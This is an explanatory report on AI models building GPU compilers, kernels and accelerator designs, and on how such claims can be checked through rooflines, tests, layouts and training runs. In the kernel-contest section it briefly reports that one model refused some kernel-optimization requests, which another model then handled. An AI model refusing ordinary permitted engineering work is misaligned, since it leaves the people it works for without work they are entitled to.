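# AI systems that design chips, compilers and kernels for AI: what has been demonstrated and how it can be checked

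## How chips, compilers and kernels are made, and what can be checked at each step

AI models run on accelerators, chips built to do their arithmetic quickly, and several layers of software turn a model into instructions for those chips. In 2026 language models took on much of the engineering of these chips and software. Working for hours or days with ordinary engineering tools, they designed accelerators, wrote compilers for graphics processors (GPUs), and sped up kernels, the small programs that each perform one operation on a GPU or other accelerator. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 produced a GPU compiler in July, and other systems went from a written idea to a chip layout within days.

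The evidence for these results varies greatly in strength. A developer may publish a chart of timings, a simulation, a layout file, a circuit running on a reconfigurable chip or, occasionally, a mathematical proof. The strength of each depends on how engineers make chips, compilers and kernels, and on which mistakes each test can catch. This section uses the multiplication of two matrices inside a language model as its example because it goes through all the stages of this work, in software or in hardware.

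### One multiplication and its speed limit

A language model handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Most of its work is multiplying those lists by matrices of learned weights. Suppose each list has 8,192 numbers, the weight matrix is 8,192 by 8,192, and the model processes 128 tokens together. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* includes an example of this size. Every number in the result is a sum of 8,192 products. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so the job takes 2 × 8,192 × 128 × 8,192 operations, or about 17 billion.

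The general arithmetic units of an Nvidia GPU are its CUDA cores, each of which can do one multiply-and-add per clock cycle. TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* lists 16,896 of them for the H100, a common data-center GPU. Tensor Cores are separate units that multiply small matrices. NVIDIA's *Developing CUDA Kernels to Push Tensor Cores to the Absolute Limit* puts their floating-point rate on the older A100 at 8 to 16 times that of the CUDA cores. The ratio varies between cards. For the L20, a smaller Nvidia card, Viperatech's reseller listing *Nvidia L20 Enterprise 48GB* gives 119.5 trillion operations a second on Tensor Cores with 16-bit numbers and 59.8 trillion for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a factor of two. A kernel that doesn't use the Tensor Cores therefore loses far more speed on some cards than on others.

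The weights sit in memory outside the processor, so the time a job takes also depends on memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can be moved to the processor. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, lists the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At two bytes per number, the example moves about 138 million bytes, which takes 41 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes 17. If the chip does both at once, the job still takes at least 41 microseconds, and speeding up the arithmetic would not help. Processing one token instead of 128 would hardly reduce the time either, because nearly all of the same bytes must still move. On a GPU, arithmetic becomes the limit only above roughly 300 tokens.

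Engineers call this ceiling the roofline:

attainable speed ≤ min(peak arithmetic rate, memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)

The example performs 124 operations per byte, so its ceiling on an H100 is about 416 trillion operations a second, well under half of the chip's peak. A kernel's speed is hard to judge without a figure like this for comparison. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, a 2026 textbook chapter, gives the example of a kernel that runs at 330 trillion operations a second, about a sixth of the roughly 2,000 trillion that the newer B200 can sustain. The ceiling is also a little optimistic. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, H100s and B200s usually reach only 80 to 85% of their rated arithmetic peak.

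### From model code to machine code

Researchers mostly write models in PyTorch, a Python library in which the whole multiplication takes one line. PyTorch runs that line by calling cuBLAS, Nvidia's collection of matrix kernels. These are usually a good choice because Nvidia's engineers have tuned them for years. But cuBLAS is proprietary and hard to customize, so if a team wants something it does not offer, such as a multiplication that applies the model's next function before the result goes back to memory, someone has to write a new kernel.

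Programmers traditionally write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++, and arrange nearly everything by hand. Triton, an open-source language and compiler with Python-like syntax, automates most of this work. According to DigitalOcean's table, the programmer still divides the problem into blocks, while the compiler handles fast on-chip memory, synchronization between threads and the use of Tensor Cores.

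The blocks, or tiles, matter because of the memory limit. A program that fetched two numbers from memory for every multiplication would spend almost all its time fetching. A tiled kernel instead computes a square patch of the result, loads the strips of the two matrices which that patch needs, and uses each loaded number many times. MLC calculates that, for 16-bit numbers, the kernel performs 8 operations per byte loaded with 16-by-16 tiles and 32 with 64-by-64 tiles. The order in which the tiles are computed also affects how much must be loaded. In a nine-by-nine grid, computing the first nine tiles row by row means loading 90 blocks of input, while computing them in compact groups means loading 54. The *Matrix Multiplication* tutorial in the Triton language's documentation reports that this regrouping can lift an A100 from 220 to 245 trillion operations a second. Optimizing a kernel consists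 largely of such rearrangement, which changes neither the mathematics nor, apart from rounding, the answer.

The compiler then translates the source into machine code in stages. Each form the program takes between the two is called an intermediate representation (IR). Compilers use IRs because some improvements are easier to make on a form that is neither human-readable source nor the instructions of a particular chip. For Nvidia hardware, Triton's translation ends in PTX, which NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes as the instruction set of a hypothetical processor. Nvidia's ptxas program converts PTX into the binary code of a real GPU. The driver can also do this when the program starts, so old PTX runs on GPUs released years later.

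Nvidia notes that its ptxas tool behaves more like a compiler than like a traditional assembler, which would translate line by line. If an AI model writes a GPU compiler that emits PTX, ptxas still does a substantial part of the optimization, so the final speed is partly due to ptxas.

### Checking a kernel

A kernel that compiles obeys the rules of its language but may still multiply matrices incorrectly. To check its results, engineers run it and a kernel they trust on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The test in the Triton tutorial is typical. It generates one pair of random 512-by-512 matrices, multiplies them with the new kernel and with PyTorch, and passes the kernel if no entry differs by more than 0.01. The test needs this tolerance because computers round numbers, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results.

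Passing the test shows only that the outputs agree for that pair of matrices. The kernel contains special code for matrices whose sides are not a multiple of the tile size. This code has no effect in the test because every tile size in the tutorial's list divides 512 exactly, so many mistakes in it would go unnoticed. The tutorial then times the kernel at 31 sizes, from 256 to 4,096, without comparing the outputs again. This is fine for a tutorial, but a developer who claims a record needs wider tests.

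Timings can also mislead, even when they are accurate. Speedup is the running time of an existing program, the baseline, divided by the running time of the new one, so a value below 1 means the new program is slower. At size 4,096 the tutorial's kernel ran at 195 trillion operations a second and cuBLAS at 221, a speedup of 0.88. At 1,792 the speedup was 1.10, and at 1,920, a size only 7% larger, it was 0.79. Across all 31 sizes the kernel beat cuBLAS twice and tied three times, so reporting only the 1,792 result would make the kernel look faster than it usually is.

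A kernel's measured time also depends on what work is included in the timing. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* warns that one Python call may launch several kernels, copy data or wait for earlier work, and advises timing the same span of work in every program compared. A kernel is also only a small part of a working system, so a faster kernel may not make the system faster. *When a Faster Kernel Doesn't Speed Up Serving* (Chen, Wang and Fang, 2026) describes a change to a model running on eight AMD accelerators that cut one kernel's time from 0.190 to 0.125 milliseconds per call, while the total GPU time for the workload went up.

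### From specification to simulated circuit

The same multiplication can also be implemented as a circuit. In its simplest form, a hardware matrix multiplier is a grid of small units that each multiply two incoming numbers and add the product to a running total.

Work on a chip starts with a specification, a document that defines what the chip must do, how fast it must run, and what connections it must have. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) includes the specifications given to its chip-designing agent. They range from a few sentences to several pages. One of them, for an accelerator that handles part of a language model's work, requires a 125 MHz clock and does not require the design to handle any error conditions. This is a reasonable simplification, but it shows why people have to use judgment to review a specification. Every later test compares the circuit with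 the specification, so a circuit that fails on invalid input counts as correct if the specification allows it.

Designers then write a register-transfer level (RTL) description of the circuit's logic, usually in a language called Verilog. The code specifies what each register, a small store of bits, will hold after the next clock tick, given what all the registers hold now. For one unit of the multiplier, it might set the total at each tick to the old total plus *a* times *b*. Each line describes permanent hardware that works at the same time as all the rest, although the code looks like a program.

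A simulator executes this description in software. Engineers give the same inputs to the simulated circuit and to a reference model (a trusted program for the same function), then compare the outputs. This method finds many bugs, but there are usually too many possible inputs to test them all. For a unit that adds or subtracts two 32-bit numbers, Krishna and colleagues report that their agent ran 918,000 test cases, including values on which such units tend to fail. Two 32-bit inputs have about 18 billion billion combinations, so the tests covered roughly one in 20 trillion. Their value therefore depends on how well the agent chose the values likely to cause failures.

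Larger circuits are harder to check because simulation is slow and their behavior depends on what happened earlier. The same team's accelerator works with all 36 layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, but on the servers available, the agent could simulate all of them only with a context of 64 tokens. A context of 32,000 tokens would have needed a server farm or special emulation hardware. The 64-token test would miss a fault that first appears when a memory region fills up at token 5,000.

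Comparing results is also difficult because the accelerator used 16-bit arithmetic where it could, so its outputs differed slightly from those of the reference model. Any difference might have been harmless rounding or a bug, and the agent had to trace each one to its cause. Most were reasonable compromises on accuracy, but the agent also found a real error in a unit that computes exponentials, which used a polynomial that was too inaccurate for some inputs.

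Engineers measure coverage, which is the share of a design's code, or of a list of expected behaviors, that their tests have exercised. Low coverage means the tests have missed much of that code or list. High coverage is only limited evidence that the design is correct, because a test can exercise every line of a multiplier without comparing the product with the right answer, and leaving a behavior off the list does not lower the score. Formal methods prove a property for all inputs, so they do not depend on which inputs are tested, but they have drawbacks of their own.

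### Layout, and whose gates it uses

So far the circuit has no physical form. Synthesis software such as the open-source Yosys translates the RTL into standard cells, which are ready-made logic gates from a library that lists each gate's size and delay. An automatic equivalence check can prove that the network of gates behaves like the RTL, but it does not detect errors in the RTL itself.

Layout software then arranges the gates on a rectangle of silicon. It usually fixes the outline and the power supply first, then places the gates, builds the network that carries the clock signal, and routes the wires. VLSIDA's *OpenROAD Flow Scripts (ORFS) and OpenROAD* describes these steps for an open-source tool set. Wires slow signals down, so in the flow described in OpenROAD's documentation, the last timing check comes after routing, when the software can calculate the resistance and capacitance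 of every wire.

Designers aim for timing closure, meaning that every signal path in the layout is fast enough for the target clock rate. At 125 MHz, a signal has 8 nanoseconds to travel from one register through the gates to the next register. At 3.2 GHz, it has about 0.3 nanoseconds. A single late signal can make a result wrong. Designers fix slow paths by moving gates, choosing stronger ones, or changing the RTL to split a long calculation across two clock cycles. Changing the RTL changes the circuit, so it must be simulated again. Two further checks compare the layout with the manufacturer's geometric rules and with the intended network of gates. The output is a file, commonly in the GDSII format, that describes the shapes on every layer of the chip.

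A layout that passes its checks shows that the circuit fits in a certain area and should run at a certain speed, if the library's figures are accurate. It doesn't show that the circuit works correctly, because a circuit that multiplies incorrectly can pass the same checks. Power estimates also depend on an assumption about how active the circuit will be.

The result depends heavily on the cell library. A foundry, the company that manufactures chips, supplies its own libraries with data for its production process, and it normally shares them only under confidentiality agreements. Researchers who want to publish often use free substitutes. Nangate 45 nm is an open library for a generic version of an old generation of chips, and ASAP7 is an academic prediction of a 7-nanometer process. No factory makes chips with either. Krishna and colleagues report an encryption circuit that reaches 3.2 GHz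 in ASAP7, with the library set to transistors of typical speed. A commercial team would also need the design to work with slow transistors, because every production line makes some. That speed is useful for comparing two circuits in the same library, but much less useful for predicting what a customer could buy. Repeating the layout with a commercial library gives stronger evidence, as Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) did in *CHIA* for changes that AI agents made to an existing processor.

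### The side route through an FPGA

An FPGA is a chip whose logic can be rewired after manufacture. It contains many small lookup tables, each able to imitate any simple gate, along with some fixed multipliers and memory blocks. Engineers can turn a design into a physical circuit within hours by loading it onto an FPGA, and they can correct a mistake by loading a new version.

The main advantage of an FPGA is that it runs a design far faster than a software simulator, so tests can include long inputs and complete programs. Cui and colleagues use ordinary simulation for short tests and FPGA-accelerated simulation for longer ones. Their agents' processor designs had to complete a standard benchmark suite of more than 25 trillion instructions without error. The suite still covers only a sample of all possible behavior, but it reaches states that a 64-token run would not.

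An FPGA does not show how fast the final chip will be or how much power it will use, since lookup tables are larger and slower than real gates. It may also hold a different circuit from the chip. The encryption design has a 1 GHz FPGA version and a 3.2 GHz chip layout, and the agent gave them different internal structures because the arrangement that suits lookup tables is slow in standard cells, and vice versa. Testing one version on a board would not show that the other's RTL is correct. Fitting a design to an FPGA produces only a software report, much as chip layout does, so the design has to run on the FPGA before it counts as tested in hardware.

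### Tape-out and the price of a mistake

Sending the finished layout for manufacture is called tape-out. The foundry turns the layout into a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer onto silicon, and working chips come back months later if all goes well. Engineers can then measure the chip's actual clock rate and power consumption for the first time, and see how it runs its software.

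In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents on chip projects reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024, and the overwhelming majority needed several rounds. Siemens sells verification tools, and the survey relies on what participants said about their own projects (320 on manufactured chips and 284 on FPGAs, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*). But both editions recruited people in the same way, so the fall is hard to dismiss. Logic errors remain a major cause of repeat rounds, along with firmware, power, clocking and security. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* notes that a product can still fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if the team has reached its coverage goals, passed its proofs and booted its software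 on an emulator.

Krishna and colleagues, whose company Verkor builds the chip-designing agent, estimate that a new chip costs more than $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. They estimate that a single set of masks for N2, a 2-nanometer process, costs more than $30 million. These are round numbers, and Verkor has an interest in making chip design look expensive, but even if the true figures are much lower, mistakes in chips are still far slower and more expensive to fix than mistakes in software. A bad kernel can do harm before anyone notices, for instance by corrupting a training run, but once someone finds the fault, they can fix it by editing a file and recompiling. Fixing a fault in a chip may require new masks and months of waiting, unless software can work around it.

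Chip designers therefore try to verify a design before it is manufactured. Verification takes about half of project time in the survey, and verification and timing closure were also the most expensive parts of the work for Verkor's agent. A kernel developer can let an AI model produce a thousand candidates and discard the ones that fail. The same approach works for RTL in a simulator, where a failure also does little harm, but not at tape-out.

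A chip can pass every test and still have little use if demand for what it does has faded by the time it is finished. Verkor's accelerator has TurboQuant, a method for compressing a language model's working memory, wired permanently into its circuits. Google announced the method in March 2026. A chip project of the usual length that began that month would end between September 2027 and March 2029, and model developers may have moved to a different compression method by then.

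## A compiler written by a model: MiniTriton on Nvidia's L20

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its language model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published the weights later that month. The announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes several large engineering projects that the model carried out. One is MiniTriton, a small GPU compiler modelled on Triton that also turns Python-like code into PTX.

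According to Moonshot, K3 wrote the whole toolchain: the language, an IR that describes operations on tiles, the optimization passes, the code that generates PTX, and the runtime that launches the finished kernels. On the benchmarks that MiniTriton supports, Moonshot reports speeds "on par with or better than" those of Triton and of torch.compile, PyTorch's optimizing compiler. It adds that MiniTriton's code for Tensor Cores already rivals Triton's. MiniTriton also completed a training run of nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact program for training small language models, with a loss curve close to that of a reference run.

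A compiler is more demanding to build than a kernel because it has to handle programs its author has never seen, and a single mistake in it can spoil many of the kernels it compiles. Moonshot released the code. For *Kimi K3*, an inventory of everything that came out with the model, Diogenes / Oratis checked each component against its public page and found a minitriton repository under an open-source license, labeled as a demonstration, not a product. The announcement does not give the time K3 spent on the compiler or the instructions it received, though it gives 48 hours for the small chip K3 designed.

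### One kernel on its way through the compiler

*Triton Kernel 编译阶段* (Kokkila-Schumacher, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) traces Triton's compilation stages using the addition of two vectors, which is about the simplest kernel there is. Suppose each vector holds 100 million 32-bit numbers. The source code describes the work for one block of, say, 1,024 positions. It finds the positions that the block covers, loads the numbers at those positions from both vectors, adds them, and stores the sums. The whole addition needs 97,657 blocks, and the last one has only 256 pairs of numbers left to add, so the programmer includes a mask, a condition that switches off the other 768 positions.

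Triton's compiler first parses this source into a syntax tree. According to *Triton 对 PyTorch的重要性* (2024), a Chinese blog post on Triton's importance for PyTorch, it then converts the tree into a tile-level IR, a GPU-specific IR, the lower-level LLVM IR, PTX and finally binary code. In the tile-level IR, the kernel still contains just one addition, of two tiles with 1,024 numbers each, and the work has not yet been divided into threads.

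The compiler then has to divide the tile among the GPU's threads. With 128 threads, each gets eight numbers, and a poor choice of which eight can make the kernel several times slower without changing its results. When neighboring threads read neighboring addresses, the memory delivers their data in a few wide transfers, but when the addresses are far apart, it also fetches a lot of data that no thread uses. Once the numbers are assigned, the compiler can write the load, add and store instructions for one thread. Nvidia's ptxas turns these into binary code, and the runtime starts the blocks.

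K3 built MiniTriton partly on existing tools. Moonshot describes the tile-level IR as a layer "over MLIR", an open-source compiler toolkit from the LLVM project. MLIR supplies the data structures for an IR, a way to run passes over it, and a set of ready-made lower-level IRs. Triton uses MLIR too. For both compilers, ptxas chooses the registers and the final order of the instructions. K3 therefore wrote mainly the middle stages from scratch. These stages decide how tiles map to threads and to fast on-chip memory, which accounts for much of the difference between a good GPU compiler and a bad one, so the comparison with Triton is reasonable.

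It is less clear whether K3 wrote the PTX stage itself. Triton passes LLVM IR to an existing backend, which produces the PTX. In describing MiniTriton, Moonshot refers to "a PTX code-generation pipeline", which could mean either that K3 wrote its own generator or that it connected MiniTriton to LLVM's. Writing a generator is considerably more work, and the released source code should show which K3 did.

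Triton's source code has been public for years, and K3's training data presumably included it. MiniTriton is therefore better evidence that a model can carry out a large job with many interlocking parts than that it can invent a compiler design.

A model can also translate the code itself instead of writing a compiler. *AI as a Compiler* (Costa, Castes and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether language models can replace the conventional optimizing part of Triton's compiler. MiniTriton, by contrast, is an ordinary program that runs without a model once it has been written. People can read, test and fix it, and a fix applies to every kernel they compile afterwards.

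### What the L20 allows

How impressive it is to match Triton depends on whether memory bandwidth or computing speed limits the kernel. The L20's memory delivers about 864 billion bytes a second, so a kernel must perform at least 69 operations per byte to reach the card's peak of 59.8 trillion operations a second on CUDA cores, and 138 to reach the peak of 119.5 trillion on its Tensor Cores.

Vector addition falls far short of that. For every sum it reads two 4-byte numbers and writes one, so it performs one operation per 12 bytes. Memory bandwidth therefore limits it to 72 billion additions a second, about 0.1% of the CUDA cores' peak.

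Multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes 2*n*³ operations but moves only 3*n*² numbers if each crosses the memory bus once. For 16-bit numbers, that is *n*/3 operations per byte, or 1,365 when *n* is 4,096. The table compares the minimum times for the arithmetic and the memory traffic on an L20.

| Kernel | Operations per byte | Arithmetic | Memory traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two vectors of 100 million 32-bit numbers (CUDA cores) | 0.08 | 0.002 ms | 1.39 ms |
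| Multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, 32-bit (CUDA cores) | 683 | 2.30 ms | 0.23 ms |
| Multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, 16-bit (Tensor Cores) | 1,365 | 1.15 ms | 0.12 ms |

In the vector addition, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time, so a compiler could emit twice as many add instructions as necessary without noticeably slowing the kernel. As long as the kernel reads the data in wide transfers and keeps enough of them in flight, it takes a little over 1.39 milliseconds, and so does Triton's version. Equal times on such a kernel mean that both compilers avoided the obvious mistakes and that neither could have produced a much faster version.

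The Tensor Core multiplication leaves far more room for mistakes. Tiles of 128 by 128 numbers give 64 operations per byte loaded. If all those loads came from the L20's main memory, the kernel could run at no more than 55 trillion operations a second, less than half the peak. To go faster, blocks that run at the same time have to read much of their input from the chip's cache. The compiler also has to stage data through on-chip memory, start loading the next strips while the Tensor Cores multiply the current ones, and arrange the numbers across threads in the pattern that Tensor Core instructions require, all without running out of registers. When it gets one of these wrong, the Tensor Cores have to wait. If they wait for a third of the running time, the multiplication takes 1.7 milliseconds instead of 1.15.

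The L20 is also an easier card for a new compiler to do well on. A kernel that ignores the Tensor Cores runs at most two times slower on an L20, compared with about fifteen times slower on an H100, whose CUDA cores perform roughly 67 trillion operations a second according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a technical walk through the model's design. The H100's generation, Hopper, also has special matrix instructions that the L20 lacks, and a kernel must use them to approach the H100's peak speed. Any work Triton's developers have done to support those instructions doesn't make Triton faster on an L20. Matching Triton on an L20 therefore would not show that MiniTriton can match it on the cards that train large models.

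### The chart and the missing numbers

Moonshot's evidence for MiniTriton's speed is one chart, captioned "MiniTriton CUDA-core roofline on NVIDIA L20". The accompanying text makes its boldest claim about Tensor Cores. A chart of CUDA-core performance cannot support that claim, and the text gives no Tensor Core timings.

The text gives no other timings, and it does not list the kernels, their input sizes, the number formats or the version of Triton, each of which could change the result. If most of the kernels resemble vector addition, parity is easy to reach. If they include 32-bit matrix multiplication, the settings matter, because Triton by default rounds 32-bit inputs to a shorter format and multiplies them on Tensor Cores. A comparison with code that runs on CUDA cores would then involve different hardware units and different precision. Triton also lets programmers try a list of tile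 sizes and keep the fastest, so Triton code with tile sizes chosen for another card would be easy to match.

The word "supported" narrows the claim further, because MiniTriton is a compact compiler and kernels it cannot compile do not count as losses.

Using torch.compile as a second baseline adds less than it seems to, because its code generator produces Triton code on GPUs, as the blog post *openAI Triton* (2025) explains. For kernels generated this way, beating torch.compile largely means beating Triton again. Plain matrix multiplication is different because torch.compile normally uses Nvidia's cuBLAS for it, which is much harder to beat.

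吕 (2026), in *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计*, an article on K3's technical report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, adds PyTorch's ordinary mode to the list of baselines. This baseline is the easiest to beat because PyTorch runs operations one at a time in this mode. Adding two vectors and then setting the negative sums to zero therefore moves 20 bytes per 32-bit result. A kernel that does both steps at once moves 12 bytes and can run 1.67 times as fast without any other compiler optimization. 吕 reports that MiniTriton outperforms all three baselines, again without giving figures. Moonshot is more careful, claiming that MiniTriton beats Triton only "on certain workloads".

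K3 probably wrote a working compiler that comes close to the memory limit on simple kernels. The Tensor Core claim would be a much bigger achievement if true, but verifying it requires timings for named matrix sizes. Anyone with an L20 can now produce these from the released code.

### What a loss curve can catch

The nanoGPT run tests correctness more than speed. Each training step runs the kernels forward to make predictions and then backward to compute gradients, which determine how each weight should change. The next step starts from the changed weights, so errors can carry over. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and it falls as training proceeds. Over thousands of steps, a compiler that produced wildly wrong numbers would almost certainly keep the loss from falling normally.

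Training also exposes a type of fault that a single comparison of outputs can miss. *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one from an Nvidia project in which coding agents wrote an entire deep-learning system. During one training run, the loss went wrong after many steps. The agents found that the system was reusing memory to add up gradients without first clearing it, so old values were added to new sums. Such a fault can stay hidden on a first call if the memory happens to contain harmless values. The agents fixed it and added tests that run several training steps in a row.

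But training can succeed despite many errors. A slightly wrong gradient still lowers the loss if it points roughly downhill, and the next step corrects part of the error. AdamW, the method nanoGPT uses to update its weights, also nearly cancels some errors because it divides each weight's average gradient by a running measure of that gradient's size. If a compiler bug doubled all the gradients of one matrix, this division would undo almost all of the doubling, and the loss curve would hardly change. The same bug would be serious in a program that used the gradients directly.

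A training run also covers few cases, because it repeats the same operations on inputs of the same size. By default, nanoGPT pads its vocabulary from 50,257 to 50,304 tokens, a multiple of 64, so a mistake in the masks for incomplete tiles could go unnoticed, as in the Triton tutorial's test. The run tests only the kernels that MiniTriton compiled. Moonshot writes that it validates the full pipeline, but does not list the nanoGPT operations that went through it.

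Moonshot reports "only minor divergence" from the reference. Some divergence is normal, because rounding differences between two correct compilers grow during training. Judging whether MiniTriton's divergence is harmless requires knowing how far two runs of the reference drift apart when only the order of additions changes. A more sensitive test is to compute the gradients for a single step from identical weights and compare them with a high-precision calculation, because the errors then have no later steps in which to average out.

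### VibeTensor: more code, more numbers, less speed

VibeTensor, the system from the Nvidia project, sits one layer above MiniTriton. It is an alternative to PyTorch, with its own handling of arrays, gradients and GPU memory, and many of its kernels are written in Triton. Agents produced it over about two months. People set the goals and priorities but did not review individual code changes or run the tests. The agents did that, and kept a change if the program compiled, passed its tests and agreed with PyTorch where they compared the two. VibeTensor has about 200,000 lines in total, including about 64,000 in its core and 54,000 of tests, and all of it is open source.

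Xu and colleagues published the running times in milliseconds, input sizes, number formats and software versions that are missing from Moonshot's text. Readers can therefore see where a speedup comes from, which the ratio alone would not show. On an H100, the best generated kernel for RMSNorm, an operation that rescales the numbers inside a model, took 0.13 milliseconds against PyTorch's 0.82, a speedup of 6.3. For the related but slightly more complicated LayerNorm, the speedup was only 1.06. PyTorch took just 0.47 milliseconds to run LayerNorm forward and backward on an input of the same size, so 0.82 milliseconds for the forward pass of RMSNorm alone is remarkably slow. This suggests that much of the 6.3 speedup comes from a weak baseline.

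The speed of a generated Triton kernel for attention, the operation by which a language model relates each token to earlier ones, depended heavily on the input. With large batches of the kind used in training, the kernel ran 1.54 times as fast as PyTorch's version in the forward pass and 1.26 times as fast in the backward pass. With small batches of prompts and a different arrangement of the attention heads, it ran only 0.67 and 0.66 times as fast.

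VibeTensor also shows that a system can have good kernels and a good loss curve and still be slow. Xu and colleagues trained three small models, and in each case the loss curves behaved like PyTorch's, but VibeTensor took between 1.7 and 6.2 times as long. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, one step on an H100 took 81 milliseconds, compared with 14 for PyTorch.

Part of the reason is what Xu and colleagues call a "Frankenstein" effect, in which parts that are sensible on their own combine badly. Their example is a program-wide lock that lets only one backward pass run at a time. The lock prevents certain deadlocks, so an agent that checks only for correctness has good reason to keep it. But it can also leave the GPU idle while work is queued, which tests of single kernels would not reveal.

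The same could be true of MiniTriton. A compiler's runtime has to prepare and launch each kernel, and if that is slow, training will be slow even when the kernels are fast. Moonshot describes nanoGPT's loss but not the time per step. The time per step would be one of the more useful numbers to add, because it measures the compiler and runtime together on a job that people actually run.

### The kernel contest

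The July announcement also compares K3 with other models at optimizing existing kernels. Each model worked alone in an identical sandbox and had up to 24 hours to profile, rewrite and time the kernels in four tasks. Some ran on Nvidia's H200 and some on a GPU from another vendor, which Moonshot does not name. Moonshot reports that K3 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and much better than Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

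The Yicai article gives some of K3's results from the technical report:

| Kernel | Reported result | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Attention Residuals (AttnRes) | 283.6 ms reduced to 114.4 ms | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | running time down 55.1% | 2.2 |
| Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) | running time down 73.6% | 3.8 |
| Multi-head Latent Attention (MLA) | close to the peak arithmetic rate | not given |

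These kernels put different demands on a programmer. AttnRes lets each layer of K3 draw on a weighted mix of the outputs of earlier blocks of layers. It does few operations on each number it reads, so memory bandwidth limits its speed, and the way to make it faster is to move less data. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, describes a kernel that does this by combining the steps into one operation. MLA stores a compressed record of the earlier tokens and computes ordinary attention from it. A result near the arithmetic peak on MLA suggests that K3 kept the Tensor Cores well supplied with data, which is harder than reducing data movement.

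That statement is difficult to check without knowing which card was used. A later version of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) replaces "NVIDIA H200" with "NVIDIA Hopper GPUs". The Hopper family also includes the H20, which Moonshot used for several of its other tests. The H20's Tensor Core peak is less than a sixth of the H200's, so a kernel can get close to it much more easily.

Moonshot's notes also qualify the ranking. A third party ran Claude Fable 5, and its results may include "fallback", which in Moonshot's other tests meant that Claude Opus 4.8 took over requests that Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 might have done better without interruptions. K3 may also have been familiar with this kind of work, since three of the four kernels come from its own architecture and an early version of K3 had already done most of the Moonshot team's kernel optimization late in the model's development.

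Most of the models also took small shortcuts in precision, which Moonshot accepted if the output stayed within a tolerance it does not state. A kernel that stores its intermediate results in 8 bits instead of 16 moves half as many bytes for them, and can run up to twice as fast when memory bandwidth is the limit. Engineers often make this trade deliberately, but some of the speedups may therefore come from doing less exact work, and the published figures do not separate that part from the rest.

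The KDA speedup is the largest of the three, and its significance depends most on the code K3 started from. KDA summarizes all earlier tokens in a fixed table of 128 by 128 numbers for each attention head. A plain program updates this table one token at a time, which is work the Tensor Cores can't speed up. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that faster versions process 16 tokens together, which turns the work into multiplications of small matrices. Moonshot has its own kernel of this type, FlashKDA. *Kimi K3开放日*, Moonshot AI's statement on the day it released the weights, reports that FlashKDA processes prompts on an H20 at 1.72 to 2.22 times the speed of an established open-source library. If K3 began with code as good as that library's and made it 3.8 times as fast, it may well have outdone Moonshot's published kernel, but the same speedup would be modest if K3 began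 with the plain token-by-token program.

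## Chips that exist as layouts and simulations

Moonshot's July announcement includes a chip as well as the compiler and the kernels. In a single 48-hour autonomous run, Kimi K3 used open-source design tools and the free Nangate 45 nm library to design, optimize and check a small accelerator for a "nano" language model that shares K3's architecture. Moonshot AI reports that the chip fits within 4 mm², closes timing at 100 MHz and generates over 8,700 tokens a second in simulation. Digital Citizen's *Kimi K3 AI model reportedly designed a functional inference chip* gives more exact figures of 3.981 mm² and 8,721 tokens a second.

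The start-up Verkor has published much more detail about two comparable projects, a general-purpose processor called VerCore and an accelerator called VerTQ. The speeds given for all three projects are software estimates, and they depend heavily on what the simulations left out.

### How big K3's nano model could be

A speed in tokens per second is hard to interpret without the size of the model, because a model with half as many weights needs roughly half the work per token. Moonshot does not give the size, but its other figures set limits on it. At 100 MHz, 8,721 tokens a second leaves about 11,500 clock cycles per token. The chip multiplies 4-bit weights and has 0.277 MB of SRAM, which is fast on-chip memory. If the weights are in the SRAM, there can be at most about 0.55 million of them, and K3 has five million times that number.

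A model this small needs little arithmetic. If each weight is used in one multiplication per token, 48 multipliers working every cycle are enough for 8,721 tokens a second. This is about 10 billion operations a second, while the L20's Tensor Cores can perform 119.5 trillion.

The vocabulary would also have to be tiny. With nanoGPT's 50,304 tokens, 11 weights per token would fill the SRAM, so the nano model's tokens are probably single characters. In English, 8,721 characters make about 1,500 words, while 8,721 ordinary tokens make about 6,500. The SRAM also has to hold the model's working memory. At 16 bits per entry, eight of the 128-by-128 tables that K3's KDA layers keep would take up 95% of the SRAM, so the nano model must use fewer or smaller tables.

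K3 might instead have built the weights into the chip's logic or left them in external memory. Moonshot's description suggests that the weights are stored in a memory, because it mentions "fused dequantization". This step multiplies each 4-bit integer by a scale factor as it enters the multiplier, which recovers roughly the original weight. It is useful mainly when compressed weights are read from a memory. If that memory is external, the traffic of weights onto the chip limits the model's size. The table assumes that the chip reads every weight once per token.

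| Weights in external memory | Data read per token | Traffic at 8,721 tokens a second | Traffic per clock cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.5 MB | 4.4 billion bytes a second | 44 bytes |
| 10 million | 5 MB | 44 billion bytes a second | 436 bytes |
| 100 million | 50 MB | 436 billion bytes a second | 4,361 bytes |

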